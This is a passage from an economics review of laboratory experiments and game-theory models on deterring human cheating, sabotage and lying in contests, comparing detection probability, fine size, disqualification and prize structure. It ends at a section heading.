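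Some experiments vary both the chance of detection and the size of the fine but still don't compare them fairly. In *The relative effectiveness of punishment severity and risk of apprehension* (2021), Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee had 130 students in Thailand mark their own ten-question quizzes and paid them 30 baht per correct answer. Reported scores fell as checks became more frequent, but not as the penalty grew, and they concluded that the risk of apprehension deters more. But the groups given different penalties all had a 1 per cent chance of being checked. The heaviest penalty was a fine equal to the whole reward, at most 300 baht, so the expected fine was at most 3 baht. The other groups faced check rates from 1 to 90 per cent, and their expected loss rose ninetyfold. With only about ten students in each group, the experiment could not have detected the effect of a few baht.

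### Equal expected fines

Friesen's experiment held the expected fine constant across many combinations of detection probability and fine size, and also measured attitudes to risk. In Queensland, 139 students first chose between safer and riskier lotteries. By this measure, 83 per cent were risk-averse, 13 per cent risk-neutral and 4 per cent risk-seeking. They then made 30 decisions as a firm that could either pay to comply with a regulation or risk being inspected and fined.

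In 16 periods, compliance cost more than the expected fine, so only risk-averse people had a reason to care about the balance between inspection probability and fine size. Friesen made ten comparisons in which the inspection probability rose and the fine fell to match. Compliance fell significantly in six, did not change significantly in two, and rose in two, though one of those rises could easily be due to chance. In a regression, raising the inspection probability by one percentage point and lowering the fine to match reduced compliance by slightly less than one percentage point. Students who had chosen more of the safe lotteries also complied more, which is consistent with risk aversion explaining the result. In ten other periods, the expected fine exceeded the cost of compliance, so only risk-seeking people should have responded. The results for those periods were mixed, as expected with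 only five risk-seeking people in the sample. The published article, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012), still concludes that severity deters more.

Studies of recorded crime usually find the opposite, that a higher chance of detection deters more than a harsher penalty. Friesen suggests this may be because criminals are risk-seeking and students risk-averse, and cites an antitrust experiment by Block and Gerety in which students reacted more to larger fines and prisoners to more likely detection. But when Block and Gerety measured risk attitudes separately, using hypothetical choices, they found no difference between the two groups. The crime studies are also limited because researchers must infer the detection probability from past records, and offenders may believe it is quite different.

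### Managers competing under audits

In both contest experiments that compare detection probability with fine size, a higher chance of detection appears to deter cheating more than a larger fine. *Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs* (Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues, 2006) describes a firm whose division managers compete for promotion and can look more productive by polluting more than the firm allows and hiding it.

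The instructions for the 96 students in Tennessee left out this story and avoided words such as cheating. In each round, each of three players chose the range from which the computer would draw their output, either 15 to 45 or 22 to 52, and choosing the higher range counted as cheating. The player with the highest output received 19 lab dollars and the others 7. The computer audited all three players with a stated probability, and an audit caught every cheat. Cheats were disqualified, the prize went to the remaining player with the highest output, and in two treatments cheats also paid a fine of 5. The groups changed after every round, and a session had 20 or 30 rounds.

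Against two clean rivals, a cheat has the highest output 56.2 per cent of the time instead of a third. The prize is worth 12 more than the loser's payment, so staying clean gains 4 on average. With audit probability p and fine r, cheating gains

(1 − p) × 0.562 × 12 − pr

In the model, nobody should cheat if the audit probability is above 41 per cent without the fine, or above 23 per cent with it. Everybody should cheat if it is below 16 per cent without the fine, or below 11 per cent with it. Between these levels, there is a mixed equilibrium in which all three players cheat with the same probability.

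| Audit probability | Fine | Predicted cheating | Observed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 100% | 74% |
| 20% | 0 | 76% | 63% |
| 32% | 0 | 29% | 42% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 46% |
| 20% | 5 | 27% | 53% |
| 30% | 5 | 0% | 54% |

Raising the audit probability from 20 to 32 per cent without a fine should reduce cheating to 29 per cent, and adding the fine while keeping audits at 20 per cent should reduce it to 27 per cent. In the experiment, more frequent audits reduced cheating from 63 to 42 per cent (p = 0.036), while the fine reduced it only to 53 per cent, a reduction that could be due to chance. Comparing treatments with similar predicted cheating is better than comparing treatments with equal expected fines, because the predictions already account for the lost prize. But each treatment had only 18 people, and Evans and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between 42 and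 53 per cent.

People also responded to audits much less than the theory predicts. Cheating was no lower at an audit probability of 50 per cent than at 32 per cent, although the model predicts no cheating at 50 per cent. In a regression covering all the treatments, raising the audit probability by 13 percentage points reduced cheating by about 6 points, whereas the theory predicts a reduction of about 50. The fine reduced cheating by an estimated 4.5 points, with a standard error of 4.6, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a reduction of more than 10 points.

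In every treatment, the observed rate was closer to one half than the predicted rate was, as would happen if some people chose more or less at random. Evans and colleagues also found a gambler's fallacy. Players were 18.5 percentage points more likely to cheat in the round after an audit, as though a second audit had become less likely, but the computer drew each round's audit independently.

### Sabotage under inspection

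*Sabotage and Deterrence Incentive in Tournament* (Kingsuwankul, 2017) compared doubling the fine with doubling the inspection probability. The 56 participants were economics students at two Thai universities. In each round, two players had 120 seconds for the same kind of slider task as in Vienna, and scored one point per slider, up to 48. Sabotage was forbidden, but each player could then choose to take s points, from 0 to 10, off the rival's score. The computer added a random number between −20 and 20 to each score, and the player with the higher total received 150 points and the other 50.

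Sabotage cost nothing unless it was discovered. The computer inspected both players with a known probability, and an inspection uncovered sabotage with probability s²/100, where s was the level of sabotage the player chose. A player who chose 5 therefore had a 25 per cent chance of being caught if inspected. A player caught sabotaging paid the fine and received the loser's prize.

Everyone first played ten rounds without inspections, then ten with an inspection probability of 0.4 and a fine of 20. In the last ten rounds, the fine doubled for 38 students and the inspection probability doubled for 18. A later section discusses the drawbacks of this fixed order.

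Sabotage averaged 8.65 without inspections, when a player interested only in points should always choose 10. It fell significantly once inspections began. Doubling the fine then had no detectable effect (p = 0.64), and students who faced the doubled inspection probability sabotaged less than those who faced the doubled fine (p = 0.026). Kingsuwankul concludes that more likely inspection deters sabotage better than a larger fine, even though the expected punishment is the same.

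### The lost prize

The expected fine was the same, but the expected punishment differed because a caught saboteur who would otherwise have won also loses the difference of 100 between the prizes. Equally matched players would win about half the time, so a caught saboteur loses an average of about 50 points on top of the fine. Doubling the inspection probability doubles the expected loss from both the fine and the prize difference, whereas doubling the fine doubles only the expected loss from the fine.

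The table shows the expected losses for a player who commits sabotage, assuming an inspection would always uncover it. If inspections are less likely to uncover it, all the expected losses shrink in the same proportion.

| Inspection probability | Fine | Expected fine | Expected fine plus lost prize | Predicted sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 3.67 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 36 | 3.06 |
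| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 56 | 2.03 |

Doubling the fine increases the total expected loss by less than a third, while doubling inspection doubles it. For risk-neutral players who judge every probability correctly, the model therefore predicts that the larger fine will reduce sabotage by 0.61 and the extra inspections by 1.64. Kingsuwankul derived these predictions and notes that the results agree with them. The results are therefore no evidence that people care more about certainty than about severity, since we should expect the same results from players who simply add up their losses without favouring either. The null result for the fine is also weak, because a fall of 0.61 could easily go undetected in a sample of 38.

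Kingsuwankul also suggests that people may be too optimistic about escaping detection, or may regard a rule as legitimate only if it is enforced often. Both are possible, but the experiment cannot test them because the lost prize alone predicts the same pattern. The payment method is another complication, since students received gift cards according to how their points from three randomly chosen rounds ranked within the session. A player who needs a high rank may accept a gamble that lowers their average points, in which case the risk-neutral calculation does not apply.

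The lost prize may also explain why the two literatures disagree. The fine deterred more in the individual experiments, where the liars and firms had no prize to forfeit. Stowe and Gilpatric note that in a contest the audit probability, unlike the fine, also changes the chance of disqualification. They cite later published work by Evans and colleagues as evidence that contestants respond more to audits. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov reach a similar result with a general model of law enforcement in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions* (2021). If enforcement includes rewards as well as sanctions and nobody can opt out, changing the probability of a sanction deters more than changing its size.

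The simpler of two ways to remove the confound is to let caught contestants keep the prize. In Kingsuwankul's contest, predicted sabotage would then be 125 divided by the expected fine, up to the maximum of 10. Doubling either the fine or the inspection probability would reduce predicted sabotage from 10 to 7.8, so any difference between the two treatments would have to come from attitudes to risk or misjudged probabilities.

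If disqualification has to stay, the experimenter can raise the fine until the expected loss equals that under doubled inspection. At an inspection probability of 0.4, a fine of 90 gives the same expected loss of 56. Matching the predicted sabotage of 2.03 requires a slightly larger fine, about 97, because frequent inspections also make sabotage less useful, since scores no longer decide a contest that ends in disqualification. Kingsuwankul's doubled fine of 40 was less than half of either figure.

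### Joint and separate audits

In both contest experiments, an audit covered either all the players in a group or none of them. An organiser could instead audit each player independently with the same probability. If fines are the only penalty, this makes no difference to a risk-neutral player, whose expected fine stays the same. If organisers also disqualify cheats and re-award the prize, it matters to a player whether the rival is audited at the same time.

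In an example with no fine, two equal players compete for a prize of 100, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being audited. A lone cheat who is not audited wins 80 per cent of the time. A disqualified player's prize goes to the rival, unless the rival is also disqualified. Against a clean rival, a player earns on average 0.7 × 80 = 56 by cheating and 50 by staying clean, whichever way the organiser draws the audits. Against a cheating rival, a clean player wins for certain if the rival is audited and 20 per cent of the time otherwise, for an average of 44 under both audit systems.

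Whether audits are joint or separate changes the expected payoff only for a cheat who faces another cheat. With joint audits, both are caught or neither is, so each earns 0.7 × 50 = 35. With separate audits, a cheat who escapes wins the whole prize if the rival is caught, so each earns 0.7 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50) = 45.5. Staying clean against a cheat earns 44, and cheating against a clean rival gains 6 under either kind of audit, so both players should always cheat under separate audits. Under joint audits, cheating against a cheat loses 9 compared with staying clean, and in the mixed equilibrium each player cheats 40 per cent of the time. Disqualification also creates other equilibria, which the section on several equilibria covers.

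The organiser runs the same number of tests on average in both cases. Stowe and Gilpatric prove that joint audits produce less cheating in the mixed equilibrium even when one player is ahead, and Evans and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Gilpatric with a similar result. Joint audits lose this advantage if the organiser can test often enough to deter everyone. In the example, deterring everyone takes an audit probability of 37.5 per cent under both systems, because a player who expects a clean rival does not gain from the rival's audits.

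Stowe and Gilpatric show that when players are unequal, an organiser can save further by auditing the leader less often than the trailing player and still prevent all cheating. When audits are likely, the leader is less tempted to cheat because she would be risking a prize she will probably win anyway.

Neither contest experiment included separate audits, so neither tested the predicted difference. But the tournament in Tennessee offers some evidence that players notice how audits affect their rivals. Players who had just won only because an audit disqualified someone with a higher output were 24 percentage points less likely to cheat in the next round.

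## Prize size and the gain from cheating

An organiser who cannot raise the fine or test more often can still make cheating less profitable by offering a smaller prize. For a contestant who cares only about money, the critical fine is proportional to the prize. In the contest where the critical fine is 120 for a prize of 100, it would be 240 for a prize of 200. A fine of 160 should therefore deter everyone from cheating when the prize is 100 but nobody when it is 200.

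If the organiser multiplies the prize, the fine and the cost of effort by the same factor, all earnings grow by that factor and the best choice stays the same. In theory, a ten-dollar contest can therefore stand in for a million-dollar one, as long as the fine and the cost of effort shrink in proportion to the prize.

When disqualification is the only penalty, the size of the prize doesn't affect whether cheating pays. In the same contest, a cheat with a clean rival wins 80 per cent of the time and keeps the prize after three-quarters of those wins, so cheating is worth 60 per cent of the prize on average. Staying clean is worth 50 per cent, so cheating pays more on average whether the prize is 100 or 100,000.

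If contestants are risk-averse, a fine's effect also depends on their wealth outside the contest. A fine of 50 hurts someone with savings of 100 much more than someone with savings of 10,000. Mohan, Ng and Hazari (2005) conclude in *Doping in sport* that lump-sum fines and bans are more likely to deter poorer athletes than wealthy ones, and risk-averse athletes than risk-neutral ones. They also expect these penalties to be more likely to deter athletes with high earning potential, who presumably lose more from a ban.

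### Why a larger prize differs from a smaller fine

Doubling the prize and halving the fine are not equivalent treatments, although both double the ratio of prize to fine. The table uses Wu and Bayer's shared prize with one contestant on each side, a detection probability of 25 per cent and an effort cost of one ECU per unit. The last two columns give the gain from cheating minus the expected fine.

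| Contest | Prize | Fine | Effort if both cheat or both stay clean | Gain against a clean rival | Gain against a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 80 | 22.5 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| Fine halved | 90 | 40 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Prize doubled | 180 | 80 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| Prize, fine and effort cost doubled | 180 | 160 | 22.5 | −5 | −15 |

If players care only about money, both stay clean at the starting point, and either halving the fine or doubling the prize makes both cheat. But only the larger prize makes them work harder, and it makes the net gain from cheating twice as large as the halved fine does. Someone who would give up 10 ECU to avoid cheating would never cheat after the fine is halved, because the net gain is at most 7.5 ECU. The same person would cheat against a clean rival after the prize is doubled. More cheating with the doubled prize than with the halved fine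 therefore wouldn't show that people pay more attention to prizes than to fines.

A smaller prize can increase cheating because effort responds to the prize. *Cheating in Contests* (Mohan and Hazari, 2016) analyses a Tullock contest in which athletes combine legal effort with drugs. It finds that a smaller prize or closer monitoring can lead to more doping when effort and drugs are substitutes, meaning that each adds less the more an athlete uses of the other.

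This can happen with a smaller prize. Suppose hard training costs an athlete 25 and doping costs 10 in expected fines. Doping raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points after light training but by only 5 after hard training.

| Choice | Chance of winning | Average earnings, prize 100 | Average earnings, prize 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training, clean | 70% | 45 | 17 |
| Hard training, doping | 75% | 40 | 10 |
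| Light training, clean | 30% | 30 | 18 |
| Light training, doping | 50% | 40 | 20 |

For a prize of 100, the athlete does best to train hard and stay clean. For a prize of 60, hard training is no longer worthwhile, and doping becomes the least demanding way to stay competitive. For a prize of 30, doping is not worthwhile either. The example holds the rival's behaviour fixed, whereas in a real contest the rival would adjust too. Experiments in which cheating multiplies effort, such as Wu and Bayer's, do not cover this case, because cheating in them adds more to a hard worker's performance than to a lazy one's.

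### The gap between winning and losing

In a tournament, the gain from cheating depends on the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize, not on the total prize money. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, varied the two separately. One player in each group of four, the principal, set the prizes, and the other three competed for them over 30 rounds. The principal chose a total of 300 or 600 talers, at 200 talers to the euro, and a gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 talers between the winner's prize and each loser's.

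The competitors then chose an effort e, which cost e²/70, and a level of sabotage s, which cost s²/20 and reduced both rivals' output by s. The computer added a random number between −60 and 60 to each player's output. In equilibrium, one more unit of effort or sabotage raises the chance of winning by 1/120. A risk-neutral player increases sabotage until its marginal cost, s/10, equals the gap divided by 120, which gives

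s = gap / 12

and, by the same reasoning, e = 7 × gap / 24. There was no fine, but an expected fine of s²/20 would affect a risk-neutral player in the same way as the cost of sabotage did. If the organiser doubled both the gap and this expected fine, predicted sabotage would not change.

The next table compares the predictions with the estimated increases relative to a gap of zero.

| Gap | Sabotage, predicted | Sabotage, observed | Effort, predicted | Effort, observed |
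|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4 | 4.4 | 14 | 7.1 |
| 96 | 8 | 5.3 | 28 | 13.4 |
| 144 | 12 | 6.4 | 42 | 17.6 |
| 192 | 16 | 8.2 | 56 | 20.9 |

The smallest gap between prizes increased sabotage by about as much as predicted, but quadrupling that gap added less than 4 more units instead of the predicted 12. Players also sabotaged each other when all prizes were equal, although this cost them money and gained them nothing. In the version with neutral instructions, this sabotage averaged 5.7. Doubling the total prize money while keeping the gap constant raised effort by about 9 units and had no detectable effect on sabotage.

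These estimates would be more secure if the experimenters had assigned the prize gaps at random, but the principals chose them. Because groups stayed together, a principal may have reduced the gap after seeing a lot of sabotage or widened it after seeing little. Principals do seem to have taken sabotage into account, since they offered unequal prizes in about 85 per cent of cases when sabotage was impossible but in only 59 per cent when it was possible.

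*Honesty in tournaments* (Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern for lying. Players in a two-player tournament reported the result of a die roll, and they were more honest when the gap between the prizes was small.

### Who gains from a false report

The largest prize does not necessarily produce the most cheating, because many contestants may have no realistic chance of winning it. In *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, Freeman and Gelber had 468 people solve paper mazes in groups of six. In the first round, everyone earned 20 cents per maze. In the second, each group competed for 30 dollars, split in one of three ways: five dollars for everyone, the whole sum for the winner, or graded prizes of 15, 7, 5, 2 and 1 dollars. Half the groups learned everyone's first-round scores before the second round.

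Freeman and Gelber set out to study effort but noticed that some people claimed more mazes than the rules allowed. Most of them had given up on a maze and then counted later ones, which the instructions prohibited. The table gives the average number of falsely claimed mazes per person in the second round.

| Prizes | Scores known | Scores unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Graded | 0.51 | 0.32 |
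| Single | 0.46 | 0.23 |

When people knew the scores, the effect of the prizes depended on ability. Among those in the top half of their group, the single prize led to nearly six times as many false claims as equal prizes, and graded prizes led to between three and four times as many. In the bottom half, graded prizes multiplied false claims by about two and a half, while the single prize did not increase them. Weak players had little hope of coming first, but a few extra mazes could move them from fifth place to fourth. When people did not know the scores, the differences between prize structures were not statistically significant once Freeman and Gelber controlled for false claims in the first round.

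In Schwieren and Weichselbaumer's maze contest, by contrast, weaker performers cheated more, even though only the best of six earned anything. This may be because those students could type in a higher score. In Freeman and Gelber's experiment, most of the cheating added only mazes that people had solved, which would rarely lift a weak player into first place.

### Money, rivalry and information

A larger prize increases the money a lie can bring, but it may also make people care more about winning or expect more cheating from rivals. Most comparisons between contests and individual pay do not separate these influences. In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) found more dishonesty in a contest than under individual pay when they assigned people at random. When people could choose, dishonest people chose the contest more often. But the contest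 paid the winner two dollars per solved puzzle, while individual pay was one dollar per puzzle. If two contestants have each solved ten puzzles and a coin toss breaks the tie, each expects ten dollars. Falsely claiming one more puzzle guarantees 22 dollars, a gain of 12, whereas the same lie under individual pay gains one dollar.

In *Lying in competitive environments*, Dato, Feess and Nieken (2024) held the financial gain from lying constant. Their online participants rolled a die in private and reported either a high result (five or six) or a low one. In the contest, if one player reported high and the other low, the first received £1.20 and the second £0.20. A random draw decided ties. Reporting high therefore raised the chance of the larger payment by 50 percentage points, whatever the rival reported. In the individual version, a random draw replaced the rival. The bystander version also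 included a passive person, who received whichever payment the active player did not.

In their model, a person lies if the personal cost of lying, c, is below a threshold. Let V be the difference between the two payments, w the value of winning in itself, and φ the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare. In money terms, the conditions are

- contest: c < (1 − φ)(V + w) / 2
- bystander: c < (1 − φ)V / 2
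- individual: c < V / 2

With V = 100 pence, w = 20 and φ = 0.1, the thresholds are 54, 45 and 50 pence. The contest and the bystander version differ only in w, so comparing them isolates the effect of the wish to win.

| Version | Reported high | Implied share of liars among those who rolled low |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | 57.4% | 36% |
| Bystander | 49.6% | 24% |
| Individual | 53.9% | 31% |

The last column assumes that exactly a third rolled high and that all of them reported it. Dato and colleagues at first found only a marginally significant difference between the contest and the bystander version (p = 0.073). That was after they had excluded 97 people for misunderstanding the rules, an exclusion that went beyond their preregistered plan. In 2024 they ran the contest again, with a bystander version in which an earlier participant's report replaced the random draw. In the contest 61.8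 per cent reported high, compared with 52.6 per cent in the bystander version (p = 0.04). The contest and the individual version did not differ significantly, perhaps because concern for the rival partly offset the wish to win.

In the contest with a prize of 100, a wish to win worth 20 raises the critical fine by 20 per cent, from 120 to 144. If that value stays at 20 when the prize is 1,000, the critical fine rises by only 2 per cent, from 1,200 to 1,224. The wish to win could therefore distort small laboratory contests more than large ones, although people may also care more about winning a bigger contest.

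The contest also differed from the bystander version in that the rival could lie. In *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating*, Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2021) show that this can matter. Pairs of participants in Lyon each reported 24 private die rolls, worth 0, 1 or 2 points with equal probability. Under individual pay, each player earned 18 cents per point. In the tournament, the player with the higher total earned 36 cents per point and the other earned nothing. Some pairs saw each other's reports after every roll, while others saw them only at the end. The table gives average reported points per roll, which would be close to 1 if everyone were honest.

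| Payment | Reports seen at the end | Reports seen after every roll |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pay | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Tournament, both can lie | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Tournament, rival cannot lie | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Competition clearly increased lying only when the rival could lie too. Benistant and colleagues attribute this mostly to fear of losing an unfair contest. Financial incentives may also contribute, since an honest rival takes less lying to beat. Honest totals average 24 points with a standard deviation of 4, so a player who reports 32 beats an honest rival well over 90 per cent of the time.

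Dato and colleagues surveyed a separate group of people, who rated lying in the contest as no more acceptable than lying in the bystander version. This is evidence against one possible explanation for why contestants lied more, which is that a rival who might be lying gave them an excuse.

Seeing the other person's reports after every roll increased lying under individual pay (p = 0.035) but not in the tournament. In a follow-up experiment, people on individual pay initially underestimated the average report by 13 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the tournament. Feedback may have shown people on individual pay that others were less honest than they had believed, whereas tournament players already expected most of the lying.

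### Lying at very high payoffs

Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, found that lying became less common at the highest stakes. If scruples were worth a fixed amount, they would matter less as the stakes rose, and lying would become more common. In Rennes, 560 people opened on-screen boxes containing the numbers one to six and were asked to report the first number they saw, in each of 20 rounds. They faced no rival and no penalty, but the experimenters could see who lied. A report paid 10 to 60 cents in the low treatment, 10 times as much in the high treatment and 40 times as much in the very high treatment, where a six was worth 24 euros.

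Someone interested only in money would report a six every time and so lie in about 83 per cent of rounds. People who received no information about others lied in 32.5 per cent of rounds at low payoffs, 31.6 per cent at high payoffs and 20 per cent at very high payoffs. Across participants with and without this information, the proportion who never lied rose from 36 per cent at low payoffs to 48 per cent at very high ones.

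One possible explanation is that people who already earn a good sum for an honest report value extra money less. Le Maux and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the effect of the first number on lying was similar in all three treatments. They think people's reluctance to lie grew with the payoff, but cannot tell whether people worried about their reputation, the expense to the experimenters or something else. They cite an experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy in which lying increased with payoffs once people no longer feared exposure, so the result may depend on whether the experimenters can see the lies.

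The finding is consistent with the experiments on prize gaps. Harbring and Irlenbusch's largest gap was 96 cents a round, and lying did not decline at such low stakes in Le Maux and colleagues' data either. Widening a prize gap while keeping the total constant also reduces the reward for honesty for those who lose, whereas in the Rennes experiment the reward for an honest report grew as fast as the reward for a lie.

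At low payoffs, people did not lie in 67.5 per cent of rounds, although a lie could gain them nothing in only 17 per cent. This is a problem for a theory in which only money counts. A fixed dislike of lying could explain it, but not the fall in lying at very high payoffs. Whether the dislike is fixed matters when an experimenter tries to scale a fine up with the prize. In the contest with a prize of 100, a dislike of cheating worth 10 gives a critical fine of 80, or 0.8 times the prize. The table shows what happens if the prize is 40 times larger.

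| Dislike of cheating at a prize of 4,000 | Critical fine | Critical fine relative to the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (unchanged) | 4,760 | 1.19 |
| 400 (40 times larger) | 3,200 | 0.80 |
| 800 (80 times larger) | 1,600 | 0.40 |

The critical fine stays in proportion to the prize only if the dislike of cheating grows as fast as the prize. The results from Rennes suggest it can grow faster, in which case a proportionally smaller fine would be enough to deter cheating for the larger prize. But the participants in Rennes were not competing, and a contestant playing for 4,000 may also care more about winning, which would raise the critical fine.

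## Several equilibria and what a cheating rate means

In the contest with a critical fine of 120, a player's calculation is the same whether or not the rival cheats, but only because a caught cheat keeps the prize. If the organiser also disqualifies cheats, as the Olympic rules require, there is one critical fine for a player with a clean rival and another for a player with a cheating rival. For any fine between the two, theory allows very different cheating rates.

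### A contest with two critical fines

Suppose again that the prize is 100, a lone cheat wins 80 per cent of the time and the detection probability is 25 per cent. The organiser tests the two players separately. A caught cheat pays a fine F and loses the prize, which nobody else receives. These numbers and the variations below are hypothetical. A player's average earnings are as follows.

| | Rival stays clean | Rival cheats |
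|---|---|---|
| Stay clean | 50 | 20 |
| Cheat | 60 − 0.25F | 37.5 − 0.25F |
| Gain from cheating | 10 − 0.25F | 17.5 − 0.25F |

Disqualification takes away a quarter of what the cheat would have won. This lowers the earlier gain of 30 by 20 (a quarter of 80) against a clean rival, but by only 12.5 (a quarter of 50) against another cheat. Cheating is therefore more profitable when the rival cheats too, and the critical fine is 40 against a clean rival and 70 against a cheat.

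Both players cheat if the fine is below 40 and stay clean if it is above 70. Between those values, each player does best to copy the other, so both staying clean and both cheating are equilibria. This is a coordination game.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player cheats with probability

(0.25F − 10) / 7.5

In the mixed equilibrium, the cheating rate is 17 per cent at a fine of 45 and 83 per cent at a fine of 65. It rises with the fine because a player who faces a larger fine is indifferent between cheating and staying clean only if the rival cheats more often. But people are unlikely to stay in this equilibrium. A player who thinks the rival cheats slightly more often than the equilibrium rate does better by cheating, which gives the rival more reason to cheat too. If the player instead thinks the rival cheats slightly less often, both end up staying clean.

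Now suppose an experimenter compares a fine of 45 with a fine of 65.

| What the players do | Cheating at a fine of 45 | Cheating at a fine of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay clean at either fine | 0% | 0% |
| Both cheat at either fine | 100% | 100% |
| Both cheat at 45 and stay clean at 65 | 100% | 0% |
| Both follow the mixed equilibrium | 17% | 83% |

All four rows are consistent with players who care only about money and calculate perfectly. Even if the experimenter finds no difference in cheating, the fine may still matter a great deal to each player, given what that player expects the rival to do. Comparing fines of 30 and 80 avoids this problem, since everyone should cheat at 30 and nobody at 80.

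### How players might settle on one equilibrium

At a fine of 55, each player earns 50 if both stay clean and 23.75 if both cheat. Since both prefer the clean equilibrium, one might expect them to play it. The same criterion, which game theorists call payoff dominance, favors the clean equilibrium at every fine between 40 and 70.

But staying clean is risky, because a clean player with a cheating rival earns only 20. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a second criterion, risk dominance, that accounts for this risk. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, it selects the option that earns more on average if the rival is equally likely to choose either. Here the average gain from cheating is 13.75 − 0.25F, which is zero at a fine of 55. Risk dominance therefore predicts that both players cheat at 45 and stay clean at 65, while payoff dominance predicts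 no cheating at either fine.

Differences in scruples can also leave only one equilibrium. Suppose that players meet at random and that their dislike of cheating varies evenly from 0 to 30, as in the earlier example. If a share x of the group cheats, those who dislike cheating by less than 10 − 0.25F + 7.5x will cheat. In equilibrium, these people must make up exactly the share x, which gives

x = (10 − 0.25F) / 22.5

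Cheating now falls steadily from 44 per cent without a fine to zero at a fine of 40. If nobody reacted to anyone else, each extra point on the fine would reduce cheating by 0.83 percentage points. Here it reduces cheating by 1.11 percentage points, because every person who stops cheating makes cheating less attractive to others. This example can have several equilibria only if the dislike of cheating varies by less than 7.5 across the group. A real group in which it varies widely may therefore have only one equilibrium, but an experimenter seldom knows how much it varies.

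### Giving the prize to the clean rival

Curry and Mongrain (2009), in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, argue that the prizes in a tournament determine what a contestant can gain and lose by cheating. In the working-paper version, they point out that the gain also depends on what rivals do, so there may be several equilibria. They recommend re-awarding the first prize to whoever performed best without cheating, which reduces both the problem of several equilibria and the monitoring needed to prevent cheating.

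The worked contest shows how. With re-awarding, a clean player whose rival cheats wins automatically if the organiser catches the rival, and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. Average earnings rise from 20 to 40. A cheat also benefits when the organiser catches the rival, but less, because the cheat would have won half of those contests anyway and may get caught too. Cheating against a cheat now earns 46.875 before the fine, up from 37.5. The gain from cheating is

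- against a clean rival: 10 − 0.25F, as before
- against a cheat: 6.875 − 0.25F

Re-awarding lowers the critical fine against a cheat from 70 to 27.5 but leaves the one against a clean rival at 40. Any fine above 40 then keeps both players clean, whereas without re-awarding the fine must exceed 70 to guarantee this. If the fine stays at 40, re-awarding lowers the detection probability needed to rule out cheating from 33 to 25 per cent.

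Several equilibria remain for fines between 27.5 and 40, but they are of a different kind. Each player now wants to do the opposite of the other, so exactly one of them cheats. There are two such equilibria, one for each possible cheat, and a mixed one in which each player cheats with probability

(10 − 0.25F) / 3.125

At a fine of 35 this is 40 per cent, and it falls as the fine rises. The earlier example with joint audits has the same structure, as does Wu and Bayer's shared-prize contest with one contestant on each side when the fine is between 50 and 70. The possible outcomes in both games also include one player cheating while the other stays clean.

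Whether the mixed equilibrium is plausible depends on how players are matched. When players are matched at random from a large group and cheating rises above the equilibrium rate, not cheating earns more, so the rate falls back. A fixed pair can instead settle into a pattern in which one player always cheats and the other never does.

The working paper also recommends monitoring the winner more than the loser and introducing prizes for players who don't win. In the original contest without re-awarding, the organiser carries out half a test per contest on average. If the organiser uses these tests only on winners, testing half of them, any fine above 20 guarantees that both players stay clean. This works because a cheat who wins has the most to lose and no tests are used on losers. Alternatively, the organiser can keep testing both players but split the 100 into 80 for the winner and 20 for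 the loser, with nothing for a caught cheat. The two critical fines then fall from 40 and 70 to 4 and 22, partly because the gap between the prizes is smaller and partly because even a losing cheat has a prize to forfeit.

### When one player is better

Contestants who differ in ability have different critical fines, so there may be only one equilibrium at each level of the fine. Berentsen's model of the Olympic rules re-awards a disqualified winner's victory to the rival. If the favourite is strong enough, the equilibrium passes through five stages as the fine rises: both players dope, only the favourite dopes, both dope with some probability, only the underdog dopes, and neither dopes.

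In the worked contest with re-awarding, the favourite is strong enough if she wins more than 52 per cent of the time when neither player cheats. In the table, she wins 55 per cent of the time when neither cheats, and either player still wins 80 per cent of the time when cheating alone.

| Fine | Favourite cheats | Underdog cheats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
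| 22 | 87% | 11% | 49% |
| 38 | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 70 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each row has only one equilibrium, yet the average cheating rate rises from 49 to 73 per cent when the fine rises from 22 to 38. As in the earlier example of a favourite and an underdog, the larger fine shifts cheating from one player to the other, but here one player's cheating rises by more than the other's falls. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that fines backfire. A single equilibrium gives a definite prediction, but not necessarily that a larger fine reduces cheating.

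### What an average can hide

Suppose an experimenter observes many pairs and finds that half of all players cheat. Here are three ways that could happen.

| Behaviour | Pairs with no cheat | Pairs with one cheat | Pairs with two cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pairs cheat, half stay clean | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| One player in each pair cheats | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone cheats half the time | 25% | 50% | 25% |

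We would expect the first row in the coordination game if some pairs reach one equilibrium and some the other. A moderately larger fine might then lead some cheating pairs to stay clean and leave the others unaffected. In the second row, the players in each pair have settled into opposite roles, which re-awarding encourages. In the third, changing the fine may change how often everyone cheats.

Even the full distribution across pairs cannot establish whether people randomise or differ from one another. If every participant cheats with probability one half, we expect both players to cheat in 25 per cent of pairs, one player in 50 per cent and neither in 25 per cent. We expect the same split if half the participants always cheat, the other half never do, and the experimenter matches them at random. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by observing each person's choices over several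 rounds.

### Safety in numbers

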